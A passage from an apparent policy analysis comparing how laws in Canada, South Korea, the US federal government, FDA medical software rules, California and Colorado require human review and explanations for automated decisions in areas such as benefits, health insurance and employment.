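5. health care and emergency services, apart from uses that medical device law already covered;
6. decisions by courts and administrative bodies about individuals;
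7. assistance to police officers in using their powers.

Detailed amendments followed in November. They would have required developers to make human oversight possible and the organisations running the systems to provide it, a division similar to the EU's between provider and deployer.

Civil society groups objected that the government had drafted the bill without proper public consultation. They also criticised the proposed AI and Data Commissioner, who would have been an official in the minister's department. Because that department also promotes the AI industry, the minister would have had to both encourage and regulate the same companies. Listing the classes addressed the complaint about vagueness but gave each industry a specific entry to oppose. Technology companies considered some of the classes too broad and argued that ranking online content did not belong on the same list as hiring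 or policing.

Bill C-27 was still in committee when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau had Parliament prorogued on 6 January 2025. The bill lapsed because prorogation ends all unfinished government bills. Evan Solomon, who became Canada's first AI minister in May 2025, said soon afterwards that he would not reintroduce the bill in full and wanted less emphasis on regulation.

Parliament has not enacted the bill's duties in another form. The directive still applies to federal departments, and companies must follow older privacy and human rights law and provincial rules. Since September 2023, companies in Quebec have had to tell people when they make a decision about them exclusively by automated means. On request, a company must give the reasons and principal factors behind the decision, and it must let the person put their case to an employee who can review it. This right is useful, but because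 it covers only exclusively automated decisions, a company may be able to avoid it by adding a nominal human reviewer, as under the GDPR.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the law took effect on 22 January 2026. It promotes the country's AI industry and regulates parts of it. The Act treats an AI system as high-impact if it can significantly affect people's lives, physical safety or fundamental rights and is used in a listed field.

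The fields include energy, drinking water, health care, medical devices, nuclear facilities, transport, biometric analysis for criminal investigations, and the assessment of school pupils. One entry covers judgements that significantly affect a person's rights and duties, such as hiring and loan decisions. Another covers decisions by public bodies, such as whether someone qualifies for a public service. The government can add fields by presidential decree.

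A business operator has to consider in advance whether its system qualifies, and it can ask the science ministry to confirm the answer. If the system does qualify, Article 34 requires the operator to:

- set up and carry out a plan for managing risks;
- set up and carry out a plan for explaining the system's final result, the main criteria behind it and an overview of the training data, as far as this is technically feasible;
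- protect users;
- have people manage and supervise the system;
- keep documents showing what it has done to make the system safe and reliable.

The decree requires operators to publish the main points of their plans, keep the documents for five years and name a contact person for human supervision, so an affected person can at least find out whom to approach. The Act doesn't specify whether the supervisor must approve each decision, watch the system as it runs or review a sample later. The ministry's guidelines give examples but are not binding.

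The limit of technical feasibility matters most for the explanation. A loan company might argue that it can't give the main criteria for a refusal because its model is too complex. That argument is weak if "feasible" means that some method exists, since software can compute an attribution for almost any model of tabular data. But the attribution may be unfaithful or unstable, and the Act sets no minimum quality. It is harder to decide whether an explanation counts as infeasible when the company could explain a simpler model better and that model predicts nearly as well.

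The US consumer regulator's withdrawn credit circular did not accept a model's complexity as an excuse, but the Korean wording leaves room for that argument. The argument has some merit in fields such as driving, where a system may need a complex model to work at all. It is much less persuasive for loans, because applicants need reasons and readable models are available.

The Act also distinguishes between businesses that supply AI products or services, users, and people affected by the system. Under the ministry's interpretation, an employer that buys a hiring tool for its own recruitment is generally a user, so the Article 34 duties fall on the supplier even though the employer makes the decision. Korean civil society groups have criticised this gap. The Act states, as a basic principle, that affected people should be able to receive a clear and meaningful explanation as far as is technically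 and reasonably possible. But a rejected applicant needs a specific organisation to be responsible for giving her that explanation, and the supplier may know nothing about her interview or the employer's final choice.

The ministry's interpretation of "high-impact" narrows the law further. When the Act took effect, the ministry said that hardly any service on the Korean market qualified yet. It described high-impact systems as those that make decisions without human intervention, and gave fully self-driving cars as the most likely early example. If regulators keep this interpretation, a bank could avoid the duties by having an employee make the final decision. The Act's definition does not include this condition, so a court might interpret it more broadly.

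The maximum fine is low, at 30 million won (roughly $20,000). The ministry has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, so the earliest would come in 2027. If an operator fails to set up human supervision, the ministry must first order it to correct the problem, and can fine it only if it disobeys. For a large bank, the order and the publicity around it would probably matter more than the fine.

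### High-impact AI in US federal agencies

In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how federal agencies are run, issued memorandum M-25-21. It replaced a Biden administration memorandum and merged its separate classes for AI affecting rights and AI affecting safety into one.

AI is high-impact if its output is a "principal basis" for a decision or action with legal, material, binding or significant effects. The effects may concern civil rights, privacy, health, safety, critical infrastructure, or access to services and opportunities such as housing, credit, employment and government services. The memorandum also lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact. A system can qualify whether or not a human oversees the decision.

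The agency can still argue about what counts as a "principal basis". Suppose an official rejects a benefit claim after reading a model's risk score, an income record and a letter from the claimant. The score may have been decisive, or it may only have confirmed what the official already thought. The agency would have to study how its officials use the score to find out, and it has little incentive to do so if the likely result is more work.

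Agencies must follow minimum practices for high-impact AI. They have to test a system before using it, write an impact assessment, monitor the system and train its operators. They must also arrange human oversight, intervention and accountability suited to the use, with a fail-safe where practicable. People harmed by an AI-supported decision must have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. An agency can use an existing appeals process for this.

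The memorandum gives people stronger rights to appeal a decision than to have it explained. It creates no general right to the reasons, although other laws may. The earlier memorandum required agencies to notify people when AI contributed to a decision against them, but the new one does not include this as a separate duty. A claimant may therefore have the right to a human review without knowing that a model was involved or which fact it got wrong.

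Each agency's chief AI officer can waive one or more of the practices for a particular system. The officer must determine in writing that following the practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. Some waivers could be reasonable, such as when waiting for human approval might make an emergency warning system more dangerous. "Unacceptable obstacle" is easier to interpret broadly, since an agency with a large backlog could describe almost any slow review that way. Small pilot projects can also be exempt if the agency limits and tracks them.

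US federal agencies had until 3 April 2026 to bring each high-impact AI system into compliance or stop using it. Most public evidence of compliance comes from the agencies' own annual inventories of AI uses and summaries of waivers. An inventory can show that an agency reports having tested a system or set up an appeals process, but not how many people appealed, how often reviewers changed the outcome, or whether they had time to read the file. An outsider would need this information to tell whether the oversight works.

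### Two classes in a Senate bill

The memorandum doesn't cover private companies. The Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act, which Senator John Thune and colleagues from both parties introduced in November 2023, would have covered some of them. The bill defined two classes of AI system. A "high-impact" system was designed to make significant decisions about a person's access to housing, employment, credit, education, health care or insurance. A "critical-impact" system made significant decisions in biometric identification without consent, critical infrastructure or criminal justice. Systems in both classes also had to pose a significant risk to constitutional rights or safety.

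Organisations deploying high-impact systems would have had to send the Commerce Department regular reports on how they designed, tested and monitored them. Critical-impact systems would also have needed risk assessments, and their organisations would have certified their own compliance with official standards. Organisations would have owed these duties mainly to the government, and a rejected tenant or job applicant would have gained no general right to an explanation or a human review.

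The bill's classes make more sense as a judgement about where the government itself most needs to check the risks than as a ranking by amount of harm. Losing a home because of a faulty tenant score can be worse than the effects of many infrastructure decisions, but the bill put tenant scores in the lower class. The Senate's commerce committee approved the bill in July 2024, but that Congress ended in January 2025 without passing it.

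### Self-scoring, feasibility and waivers

Canada's rules would have covered the Dutch childcare model even though officials decided every selected claim themselves. The tax authority would have had to complete the questionnaire, though it could have lowered the score by rating the impact as moderate if nobody challenged that rating. At Level II or above, a parent would have received an explanation with each refusal.

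Under the US memorandum, the agency could have argued that its principal basis for a refusal was a missing document, since the officials never saw the risk score. The months that new applicants waited for money would have been harder to defend, because the score was the main reason for their selection and the delay was a material effect. In South Korea, the model's use in public benefits would match a listed field, but the ministry's focus on decisions without human intervention could exclude the model before anyone asked what was technically feasible to explain.

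These routes leave different amounts of evidence. A Canadian department publishes its individual answers, so an outsider can add up the points, compare similar projects and find contradictions. The employment insurance assessments show that this is possible, but also that publishing the answers doesn't by itself correct them. In the United States, a waiver requires a written decision and a public summary, but an agency doesn't need a waiver if it concludes that the system was never a principal basis for the decision. The Korean limit is the hardest to check from outside, because an operator that gives a thin explanation can say nothing better was feasible, and only someone with access to the model and its data could easily show otherwise.

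The ways out of these duties also differ in what they remove. A low score in Canada removes several duties at once, including the requirement for a human decision. A US waiver can remove a single practice while leaving the others in force, so it is easier to match to the reason for granting it. For example, an emergency system could be excused from advance approval but still require testing and monitoring. Korea's feasibility limit is narrower still because it affects only the explanation. The operator must still provide human supervision, and the supervisor may have to oversee a system whose results the operator says it cannot explain.

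## Medical software whose advice a clinician must be able to check

South Korea's law relaxes the duty to explain a system if an explanation isn't technically feasible. US law on medical software does roughly the opposite by regulating developers more if clinicians can't check their products' advice. Since December 2016, section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. Developers of excluded software don't need the clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that many devices need before they go on sale.

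### The four conditions

The statute, which the official publisher govinfo reproduces, excludes a software function only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
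3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" for those recommendations, because the developer does not intend her to rely primarily on them when she decides about a patient.

The restriction on images and signals keeps much of medical AI under regulation. Software that looks for tumours on scans, for example, is a device even if a doctor can follow every step. Software that advises patients directly is also a device, since a patient isn't a health care professional.

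The review condition depends on what the developer intends, much like classification under the EU's AI Act. The software doesn't clearly lose its exclusion if busy doctors accept every suggestion without checking it.

The government can still regulate an excluded function if it finds that using it is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. It must publish its evidence, allow at least 30 days for comments and consider factors including whether professionals have a reasonable opportunity to review the basis of the advice. Canada's questionnaire starts with an estimate of harm, whereas the US statute starts with the kind of software and whether someone can check it, and treats serious harm as an exception that the government must prove.

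### What the clinician must be able to see

In FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document that is not binding, the agency recommends that developers satisfy the review condition by disclosing:

- the product's purpose, and which clinicians and patients it is for;
- the medical information it needs, how to obtain it and what quality it must have;
- in plain language, the general approach (such as an expert panel, a statistical model or machine learning), the data behind it, and the results of the studies that validated it;
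- with each output, relevant facts about the patient and anything unknown, such as a missing test result.

A developer can put most of this information in a manual. Only the facts about the patient and the gaps in the patient's data have to appear with each output. The FDA expects adequate background information in plain language, even when the software is complex or proprietary.

Two of the agency's examples differ mainly in the information they give the clinician. Both products search a database of clinical studies using the patient's diagnosis and demographic details, then rank authorised treatments. The product for cancer drugs is not a device. It gives the clinician the full study reports, summarises the strength of each study and identifies those that most closely match the patient. The product for depression is a device because it provides neither the full reports nor the closest matches.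 Its developer could apparently escape regulation by adding both, without making the ranking more accurate.

A third example is an algorithm that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. The developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and discloses its purpose and overall performance. But clinicians can't see what information it takes from the record, how the cases were distributed across sites and groups of patients, or which variables most influenced a recommendation. The FDA therefore classes it as a device. This implies that a trained algorithm could avoid that classification if its developer supplied these details.

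The FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the review condition, because the clinician probably won't have time to review anything, however much the software discloses. It also considers automation bias, which can lead clinicians to follow wrong advice or to do nothing because no prompt appeared. Urgency makes this bias worse by leaving less time to consider other information.

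A tool that predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can stay outside FDA oversight, but not if it predicts an event within the next 24 hours. The lawyers Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, say it is unclear how far ahead a tool must predict to avoid review.

Medical software doesn't qualify for the exemption if its advice is for urgent decisions. This makes sense, because if the clinician can't examine the advice in time, somebody should examine the product beforehand. Under the US memorandum on federal agencies' use of AI, by contrast, urgency can justify waiving human review.

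### What the FDA relaxed in January 2026

Critics of the FDA's September 2022 guidance, including the senator who now chairs the Senate health committee, argued that it imposed conditions Congress had not written, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The law firm King & Spalding counted four separate requirements in the agency's reading of the recommendation condition alone (*FDA's Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance*). The FDA replaced the 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026 without asking for public comment, and reissued the new version with a minor correction on 29 January.

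The 2022 wording survives in a consultancy's transcript, Innolitics' *FDA Guidance Clinical Decision Support Software*. The main differences are:

| | 2022 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One specific recommendation | Device | Still a device, but the FDA won't enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions |
| Risk score for a disease | Device | The FDA won't enforce the rules for some scores |
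| Time-critical use | Fails the recommendation and review conditions | Fails mainly the review condition |
| Description of the method | Summary of the logic or methods | Summary of the general approach, in as much detail as suits the user |

The change on time-critical use has little practical effect, because software that fails any one condition is a device, and urgency still counts under the review condition. Two FDA officials confirmed this role for urgency in a March webinar (Faruq and Deoras, 2026, in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*).

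The change on single recommendations matters more. In 2022 the agency warned that clinicians were more likely to accept a single answer uncritically than one from a list. The new guidance omits this warning and gives no evidence against it. The change can reasonably be defended on the grounds that if only one antibiotic suits a patient, listing two unsuitable ones won't make the doctor think harder. But the developer must first judge whether only one option is appropriate, and it has a commercial reason to conclude that this is so.

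The FDA also asks for less detail about the method and advises developers to avoid overloading clinicians with information. Gonzalez and Newberger welcome this because they considered the 2022 disclosures almost impossible to provide. But they question whether the agency has put innovation ahead of patient safety, and warn that risk scores may endanger patients if developers haven't validated them properly. The FDA can later withdraw its leniency on single recommendations and risk scores, since it has only promised not to enforce the rules.

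### A drug alert and a sepsis alarm

Suppose a doctor prescribes a non-selective beta blocker, a heart drug that can narrow the airways, to a patient with asthma. The software compares the prescription with the diagnosis in the patient's record and displays a warning that links to the drug's official label. The FDA lists this kind of alert as an example of software that is not a device, provided it meets the review condition. The alert can easily meet that condition because the doctor can read the label, check the diagnosis and perhaps remember that the asthma entry was a mistake.

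A clinician can review the basis of a warning only if the software shows one. If its list of drug interactions is out of date, she may see no warning and assume the drug is safe. The FDA recommends that developers keep such sources current.

Suppose a hospital uses a neural network to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from vital signs and laboratory results. The software sounds an alarm when the risk is high. It is a device under the guidance because it gives a specific diagnostic output for an urgent decision. If it analyses hourly readings, it may also fail the condition on patterns and signals. The network's opacity does not affect this classification, because a points table that a nurse could add up in her head would also be a device if it set off the same alarm.

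The FDA can authorise a neural network as a medical device without requiring it to be interpretable, if the evidence shows that it is safe and effective. In April 2024 it authorised Sepsis ImmunoScore, a machine learning tool for sepsis.

Evidence about such software is valuable when it comes from outside the developer. The software company Epic had supplied hundreds of US hospitals with a proprietary sepsis model that the FDA had not cleared. Andrew Wong and colleagues tested it on about 38,000 hospital stays in Michigan and published the results in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021. The model missed 67 per cent of patients with sepsis. Its AUC was 0.63 (0.5 is equivalent to guessing), below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

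### Whether anyone can review a neural network's advice

A doctor is familiar with the drug alert's source, inputs and reasoning. With a neural network, she can check the inputs and read about the training data and test results, but she can't follow a calculation that may involve millions of numbers with no medical meaning. A post-hoc explanation could show her which variables mattered most, but, as with loan refusals, two explanation methods may give different answers about the same patient.

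The FDA names machine learning among the approaches a developer can describe, so it evidently doesn't expect clinicians to retrace the calculation. A clinician can still form her own view of the patient and compare it with the software's advice. This works well if the software does something she could do herself with more time, but badly if the software is useful because it finds patterns doctors can't see, since she then has little basis for disagreeing. Experiments with radiologists and other clinicians have tested how well they make such comparisons.

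Some researchers would rather rely on proof of accuracy. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors already prescribe drugs whose mechanisms nobody fully understands, because trials show that they work. Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues wrote in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021 that current explanation methods offer little reassurance about a single decision, and recommended rigorous validation instead.

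This is a good argument for testing, but the Epic results show that accuracy reported by a developer may not hold in another hospital. Tests can also miss an error that is built into the data. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described models for predicting pneumonia deaths that had learned that asthma lowered the risk, because hospitals had sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did well. A neural network was the most accurate model, but the researchers decided not to use it on patients after a readable model trained on the same data revealed the asthma rule. The rule would probably have improved a model's score on a test that used more records from the same hospitals.

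In effect, the statute lets developers choose between offering advice that a clinician can check and providing evidence that the FDA can check. This is sensible for most products, but the 2026 leniency weakens it. Some risk scores can now reach doctors with only a general description of the method and with validation results that no regulator has examined. Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) reports that the agency also withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software on 7 January. The reissued decision-support guidance still refers readers to the withdrawn document.

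### Insurers that refuse in bulk

The same subsection of the statute excludes administrative software from the definition of a device, including software for processing claims and for the "determination of health benefit eligibility". The review condition doesn't apply to this software, so an insurer can use it to help refuse payment for a treatment without anyone having to show that a doctor could check the basis for the software's output.

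In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused over 300,000 payment claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A system called PxDx compared each patient's diagnosis with the tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for that diagnosis. Doctors could then sign the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. Cigna replied that PxDx was a simple sorting tool, not AI, and that it sped up payment for routine procedures. It also said that the patients had already received the care.

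Cigna's last point is relevant to the possible harm, which is smaller because a wrong refusal of this kind leads to an unpaid bill rather than a delayed operation. But Cigna didn't explain in its reply what the doctors' signatures added. PxDx seems to have been easy to interpret, since a doctor could have looked up the diagnosis, the procedure and the rule, but nobody could do that at 1.2 seconds per claim. Even a requirement that software enable review would not have prevented this, because the doctors also needed time to review the claims and a reason to do so.

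In 2023, the news outlet STAT reported on a different tool, nH Predict, which a UnitedHealth subsidiary used to estimate how long older patients would need care after leaving hospital. STAT reported that managers pressed staff to keep stays close to the prediction. UnitedHealth replied that the tool was only a guide and that coverage decisions followed Medicare's criteria. Patients' families sued, claiming that over 90 per cent of appealed refusals were reversed. Very few patients appealed, so this figure, like the success rate of the Dutch objections, doesn't show what share of all refusals were wrong.

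### California's SB 1120 and later laws

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act (SB 1120), passed in September 2024, took effect on 1 January 2025. It bars an insurer's software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may decide that a treatment is not medically necessary. The reviewer must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

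The act covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", so an insurer can't avoid it by calling its system simple sorting. The tool may not base its output solely on data about groups of patients, and state regulators must be able to inspect it. Insurers can still use software to approve care quickly. Similarly, Canada's model for study permits can approve applicants but not refuse them.

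Before SB 1120, California already allowed only licensed professionals to issue refusals and required insurers to give the clinical reasons for them. The act therefore mainly adds restrictions on the tools. It sets no minimum time for a review and doesn't require insurers to record how long each one took. A doctor who signs fifty refusals at once without opening a file would clearly break the law, but one who reads each file briefly and nearly always agrees with the software would be as hard to judge as a loan officer who does the same.

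Several states passed related laws in 2025. Texas prohibits automated systems from making an adverse decision wholly or partly on their own. Arizona requires an insurer's medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually and exercise independent judgement, starting in July 2026. Maryland and Nebraska also restrict insurers' use of AI in these decisions. In February 2024, the federal Medicare agency clarified that private Medicare plans can't end a patient's coverage based on a predicted length of stay alone.

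State insurance laws don't reach everyone, because federal law governs many employers' self-funded plans and private Medicare plans. Patients' lawsuits have been the most visible challenges to insurers. In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth over nH Predict because Medicare law overrode them. He let the contract claims continue because UnitedHealth had told patients in its policy documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions.

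## Human review of automated decisions in US state law

California's SB 1120 allows only licensed professionals to deny medical care. The state took longer to protect workers flagged for dismissal by their employer's software, as its governor vetoed a bill in 2025 before signing a narrower one in September 2026. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, delayed it in 2025 and voted in 2026 to replace it with a weaker one. California's dismissal law requires human review before a worker is dismissed, while Colorado's replacement law offers it afterwards to workers who ask.

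### California's vetoed bill

The California Legislature's *SB 7* (2025), a bill by Senator Jerry McNerney, would have regulated employers' use of automated decision systems, which turn data about people into a score, classification or recommendation. Employers would have had to notify workers before using such a system and tell job applicants about it. They could not have relied solely on a system to discipline or dismiss someone, or used customer ratings as the only or main input for decisions about workers.

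Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 13 October 2025. In his veto message, quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), he objected to "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools". He also thought customer ratings could help employers reward good workers, and wanted legislation to address specific misuses of them. According to the law firm Mintz's *Newsom Nixes No Robo Bosses Act* (2025), he added that forthcoming privacy rules already "partially covered" some uses, but did not explain which.

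His complaint about notices is partly fair, since workers would learn little from a notice about every scheduling tool. But none of these objections was an argument against requiring human review of dismissals, so McNerney could base a second bill on that requirement.

### What SB 947 requires

Newsom signed the second bill, SB 947 (the "No Robo Bosses" Act), on 30 September 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), requires no notice before use, creates no duties towards job applicants and doesn't limit the use of customer ratings. Its rules on review and notice cover only discipline and termination. A worker who loses a promotion or bonus because of a score therefore gets neither review nor notice, unless the loss counts as discipline.

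An employer may never rely on the system's output alone. If it relies on the output "primarily", a person must corroborate the decision and the worker must receive a notice. If it relies on the output less than that, neither requirement applies. The act doesn't define "primarily", so an employer has an incentive to describe a score as one factor among several, much as a US federal agency can dispute that a score was the "principal basis" for a decision.

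The reviewer can corroborate the decision using the data behind the output "or other relevant corroborating or supporting information". Examples include a supervisor's evaluation, the personnel file, the employee's work and interviews with witnesses. The first "or" lets the reviewer rely on the output's data alone. A reviewer who only compares a low score with the records that produced it may catch a calculation error or a mixed-up name, but not that the records leave out half the job. The enacted text doesn't require an independent investigation, although the June version of the bill did and The National Law Review describes the reviewer's check as independent.

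If the employer can't corroborate the output, or the reviewer concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision. The clause doesn't require anyone to understand the model, but it could still make some opaque outputs unusable. Suppose software labels an employee "disengaged" and nobody can say what evidence would confirm or refute that. A conscientious reviewer can't corroborate the label, so the employer can't use it to dismiss the employee. Although the reviewer's conclusion binds the employer, the act doesn't require the reviewer to have training, time for the review or independence from the manager who wants the dismissal.

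The employer must give the worker a separate notice in plain language when it announces the decision. The notice must state that the employer relied primarily on an automated system and that a person corroborated the output, and it must tell the worker whom to contact. It doesn't have to include the score, the reasons for it or the evidence the reviewer read. On request, the worker can get a "meaningful, objective description" of her own data that the system used.

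The act also bans employers from using a system to infer protected characteristics, such as race or disability, or to predict and punish the exercise of legal rights. The Assembly committee describes a product that gives employers a "Union Vulnerability Index" for groups of staff. The ban would probably apply if an employer used such a product to dismiss likely union members, but perhaps not if the employer only read the index.

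California's Labor Commissioner can investigate, issue citations and order temporary relief, and public prosecutors can sue. The civil penalty of $500 per violation is small for a large employer, so the burden of proof may matter more. Once somebody shows that an employer used a system, the employer must prove that it did not rely primarily on the output or that it followed the rules. However, the clause that shifts this burden first refers to a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", even though legislators had removed deactivation from the rest of the bill. An employer could argue that the burden doesn't shift for dismissals, but a court would probably reject this because the same sentence ends by mentioning termination.

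The official digests in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that earlier versions of the bill covered deactivation, which means shutting a driver or courier out of a platform's app. Those versions also let workers sue for damages and gave them a copy of their last 12 months of data. The version before the Assembly committee in June also protected independent contractors, and Uber and Lyft were among its registered opponents. The final act protects only employees and gives them no right of their own to sue. They may try to use the Private Attorneys General Act, an older law that lets California employees sue for some labour code penalties. Unions can waive SB 947 in a collective agreement that has its own protection from algorithmic management.

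### The privacy agency's three conditions

The California Privacy Protection Agency began formal rulemaking on automated decisions in November 2024. Its final rules cover significant decisions about employment, housing, education, financial services and health care. Companies already using automated systems for these decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply, according to Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026). A company must tell people before it uses a system, explain the system's logic on request and usually let them opt out. It doesn't have to offer an opt-out if people can appeal to a human with the authority to overturn the decision, as Mondaq's *Automated Decision-Making Under the Microscope* explains.

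These duties apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A decision with "human involvement" falls outside them. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) quotes the three conditions, under which the reviewer must:

1. know how to interpret and use the output;
2. review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to the decision;
3. have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

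An employer therefore benefits from adding a human reviewer, as under the GDPR, but a reviewer who only signs off on decisions would not meet the second condition. The National Law Review expects the work to fall to fairly senior staff, because they have the authority to change decisions. This would make the exemption expensive for a company that makes thousands of decisions a day, and it might prefer to give the notices.

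SB 947 leaves these rules in force for companies covered by the state's privacy law. Careful human review can exempt a dismissal from the privacy rules, but the employer must still follow SB 947 if it relied primarily on the automated system's output.

### Colorado's 2024 Act and the federal challenge

Colorado's SB 24-205, signed in May 2024, was the first broad US state law on high-risk AI. It covered systems that were a substantial factor in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, education, insurance, health care, and government and legal services. Developers and deployers had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Deployers also had to manage risks, assess each system's impact and give reasons for adverse decisions. People affected by those decisions could correct wrong data and appeal, with human review if technically feasible.

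Governor Jared Polis signed the bill with reservations and expected legislators to revise it before it took effect in February 2026. Technology companies and local business groups called it vague and costly, while consumer groups and unions wanted fewer exemptions and independent audits. Attempts at a compromise failed in spring 2025 and again at a special session in August. Legislators agreed only to postpone the law until 30 June 2026.

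The federal government then took the companies' side. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. His order criticised Colorado's act in particular, claiming its rules on discrimination might force models to give false results. Elon Musk's xAI sued Colorado in April 2026, arguing that the act violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech, and the Justice Department intervened in the case that month.

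The claim about false results has some relevance to a duty to prevent unequal outcomes, since a developer might make a model less accurate to meet that duty. It is much weaker against rules on notices, corrections and appeals, which don't require the model to produce different results. The free speech argument could still apply to the notice rules, because they compel companies to make statements. Separately, the Federal Trade Commission argues in a proposed policy statement, which is not yet final, that some state restrictions affecting the accuracy of AI outputs may conflict with federal consumer law.

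### What survived in SB 26-189

On 14 May 2026, Polis signed the replacement. The text of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* removes the duties on discrimination that had attracted most of the federal criticism, but keeps weaker versions of the individual rights:

| | 2024 Act | SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | AI is a substantial factor in the decision | The output is more than a minor factor and affects the outcome |
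| Discrimination | Reasonable care, risk management and impact assessments | No separate duty, but existing anti-discrimination law applies |
| After an adverse decision | Principal reasons and AI's contribution | Description of the decision and AI's role within 30 days |
| Correction | Incorrect personal data | Incorrect personal data, but not opinions, predictions or scores |
| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, if commercially reasonable |

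The biggest loss for a rejected applicant may be the right to know the reasons, since a company could describe its decision and the system's role without explaining why it refused her. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026) would restore the duty to disclose the "principal reasons" for the outcome. Companies might argue that this goes beyond the attorney general's power to "clarify and implement" the law. The department can reply that a disclosure without reasons is of little use to people, and that legislators wanted the information to be meaningful.

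The new law improves on the old one by defining the reviewer's job. The reviewer must be trained for the review and have the authority to approve, modify or override the decision. She must consider relevant primary evidence and not "default to the system output". She also needs enough information to understand the output's intended use, limitations, types of input and the principal factors behind it. If the developer can't identify those factors, the deployer can't offer a review that meets the definition. The reviewer doesn't need the source code or the model's weights, which would rarely help her.

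The law leaves much of health care, including FDA-regulated devices and most decisions by health providers, to other rules. In Colorado, lenders can use the refusal notice that federal law requires if it also contains the information the state requires.

Connecticut's 2026 law seems to rely more on disclosure. It requires employers to explain when technology influences employment decisions, according to the National Law Review. With that explanation, a worker may know what to dispute, but she still needs someone with the authority to change the decision.

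### What "commercially reasonable" does to the right

Under the 2024 Act, a company could rarely have refused human review on technical grounds, because someone can almost always reopen a file. SB 26-189 allows a company to argue that review would cost too much to be "commercially reasonable", a term the statute doesn't define. The draft rules would list factors for deciding what it means.

If a company refuses 10,000 people a month, 5 per cent of them ask for a review, and each review takes two hours, the reviews take 1,000 hours a month, or the work of about six full-time employees. If regulators look at this total cost, the companies that refuse the most people will have the best excuse for not reviewing their cases. Comparing the cost of one review with what the person stands to lose fits the purpose of the right much better. By that test, two hours is clearly reasonable for a job but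 perhaps not for a slightly worse price on an insurance policy. Regulators could also take into account what the company saved by automating the decisions.

Even this limited right may be hard to enforce. Only the attorney general can enforce the law's disclosure and review duties. Until 2030, he must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation he considers curable. Legislators gave his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee.

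### The draft rules and the court order

Colorado's attorney general filed draft rules on 11 August 2026. According to his office's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, he planned to circulate a revised draft by 23 September, take comments until at least the public hearing on 26 October, and adopt final rules before the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Some basic points were still open in August. The department asked the public to help it choose between two tests for when the law covers a tool, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026).

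A court order of 27 April complicates this timetable. Legal 500 reports that xAI has until 28 days after Colorado adopts its final rules to ask for a preliminary injunction, which would block enforcement while the case continues. The attorney general can't start an investigation or enforcement action over any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on that request. This restriction applies to both the 2024 Act and its replacement.

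For example, if Colorado adopts its rules on 31 December 2026, xAI can file as late as 28 January. If the judge then rules on 1 May, the attorney general can act only on violations after 15 May. Companies would have legal duties from January, but nobody could enforce the new review right for the first four and a half months. The order also prevents enforcement of the 2024 duties, which on a literal reading have applied since 30 June 2026, because SB 26-189 repeals them only from January 2027.

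### The arguments of employers and workers

The California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups opposed SB 947, arguing that it regulated even low-risk tools and would expose the smallest employers to expensive lawsuits. They also feared that it would discourage the development of tools that could reduce bias in decisions. They were responding to the June version, and the final act is considerably narrower. An employer that already investigates before dismissing someone should be able to comply at fairly low cost. However, the act still defines a system broadly, and a small business may not realise that the definition covers its time-tracking software.

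In Colorado, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Colorado ADMT Comments* argues that a tool shouldn't trigger the law if a human reviews its output and exercises independent judgement, even if the reviewer usually agrees with it. It proposes testing whether the reviewer has the practical ability and authority to override the tool, not how often the reviewer does so. Frequent agreement doesn't prove deference, but a company can easily document an override power that nobody uses. If this test decided whether the law applied at all, people would lose their notice and their right to a review in the cases where the first reviewer's independence was in doubt.

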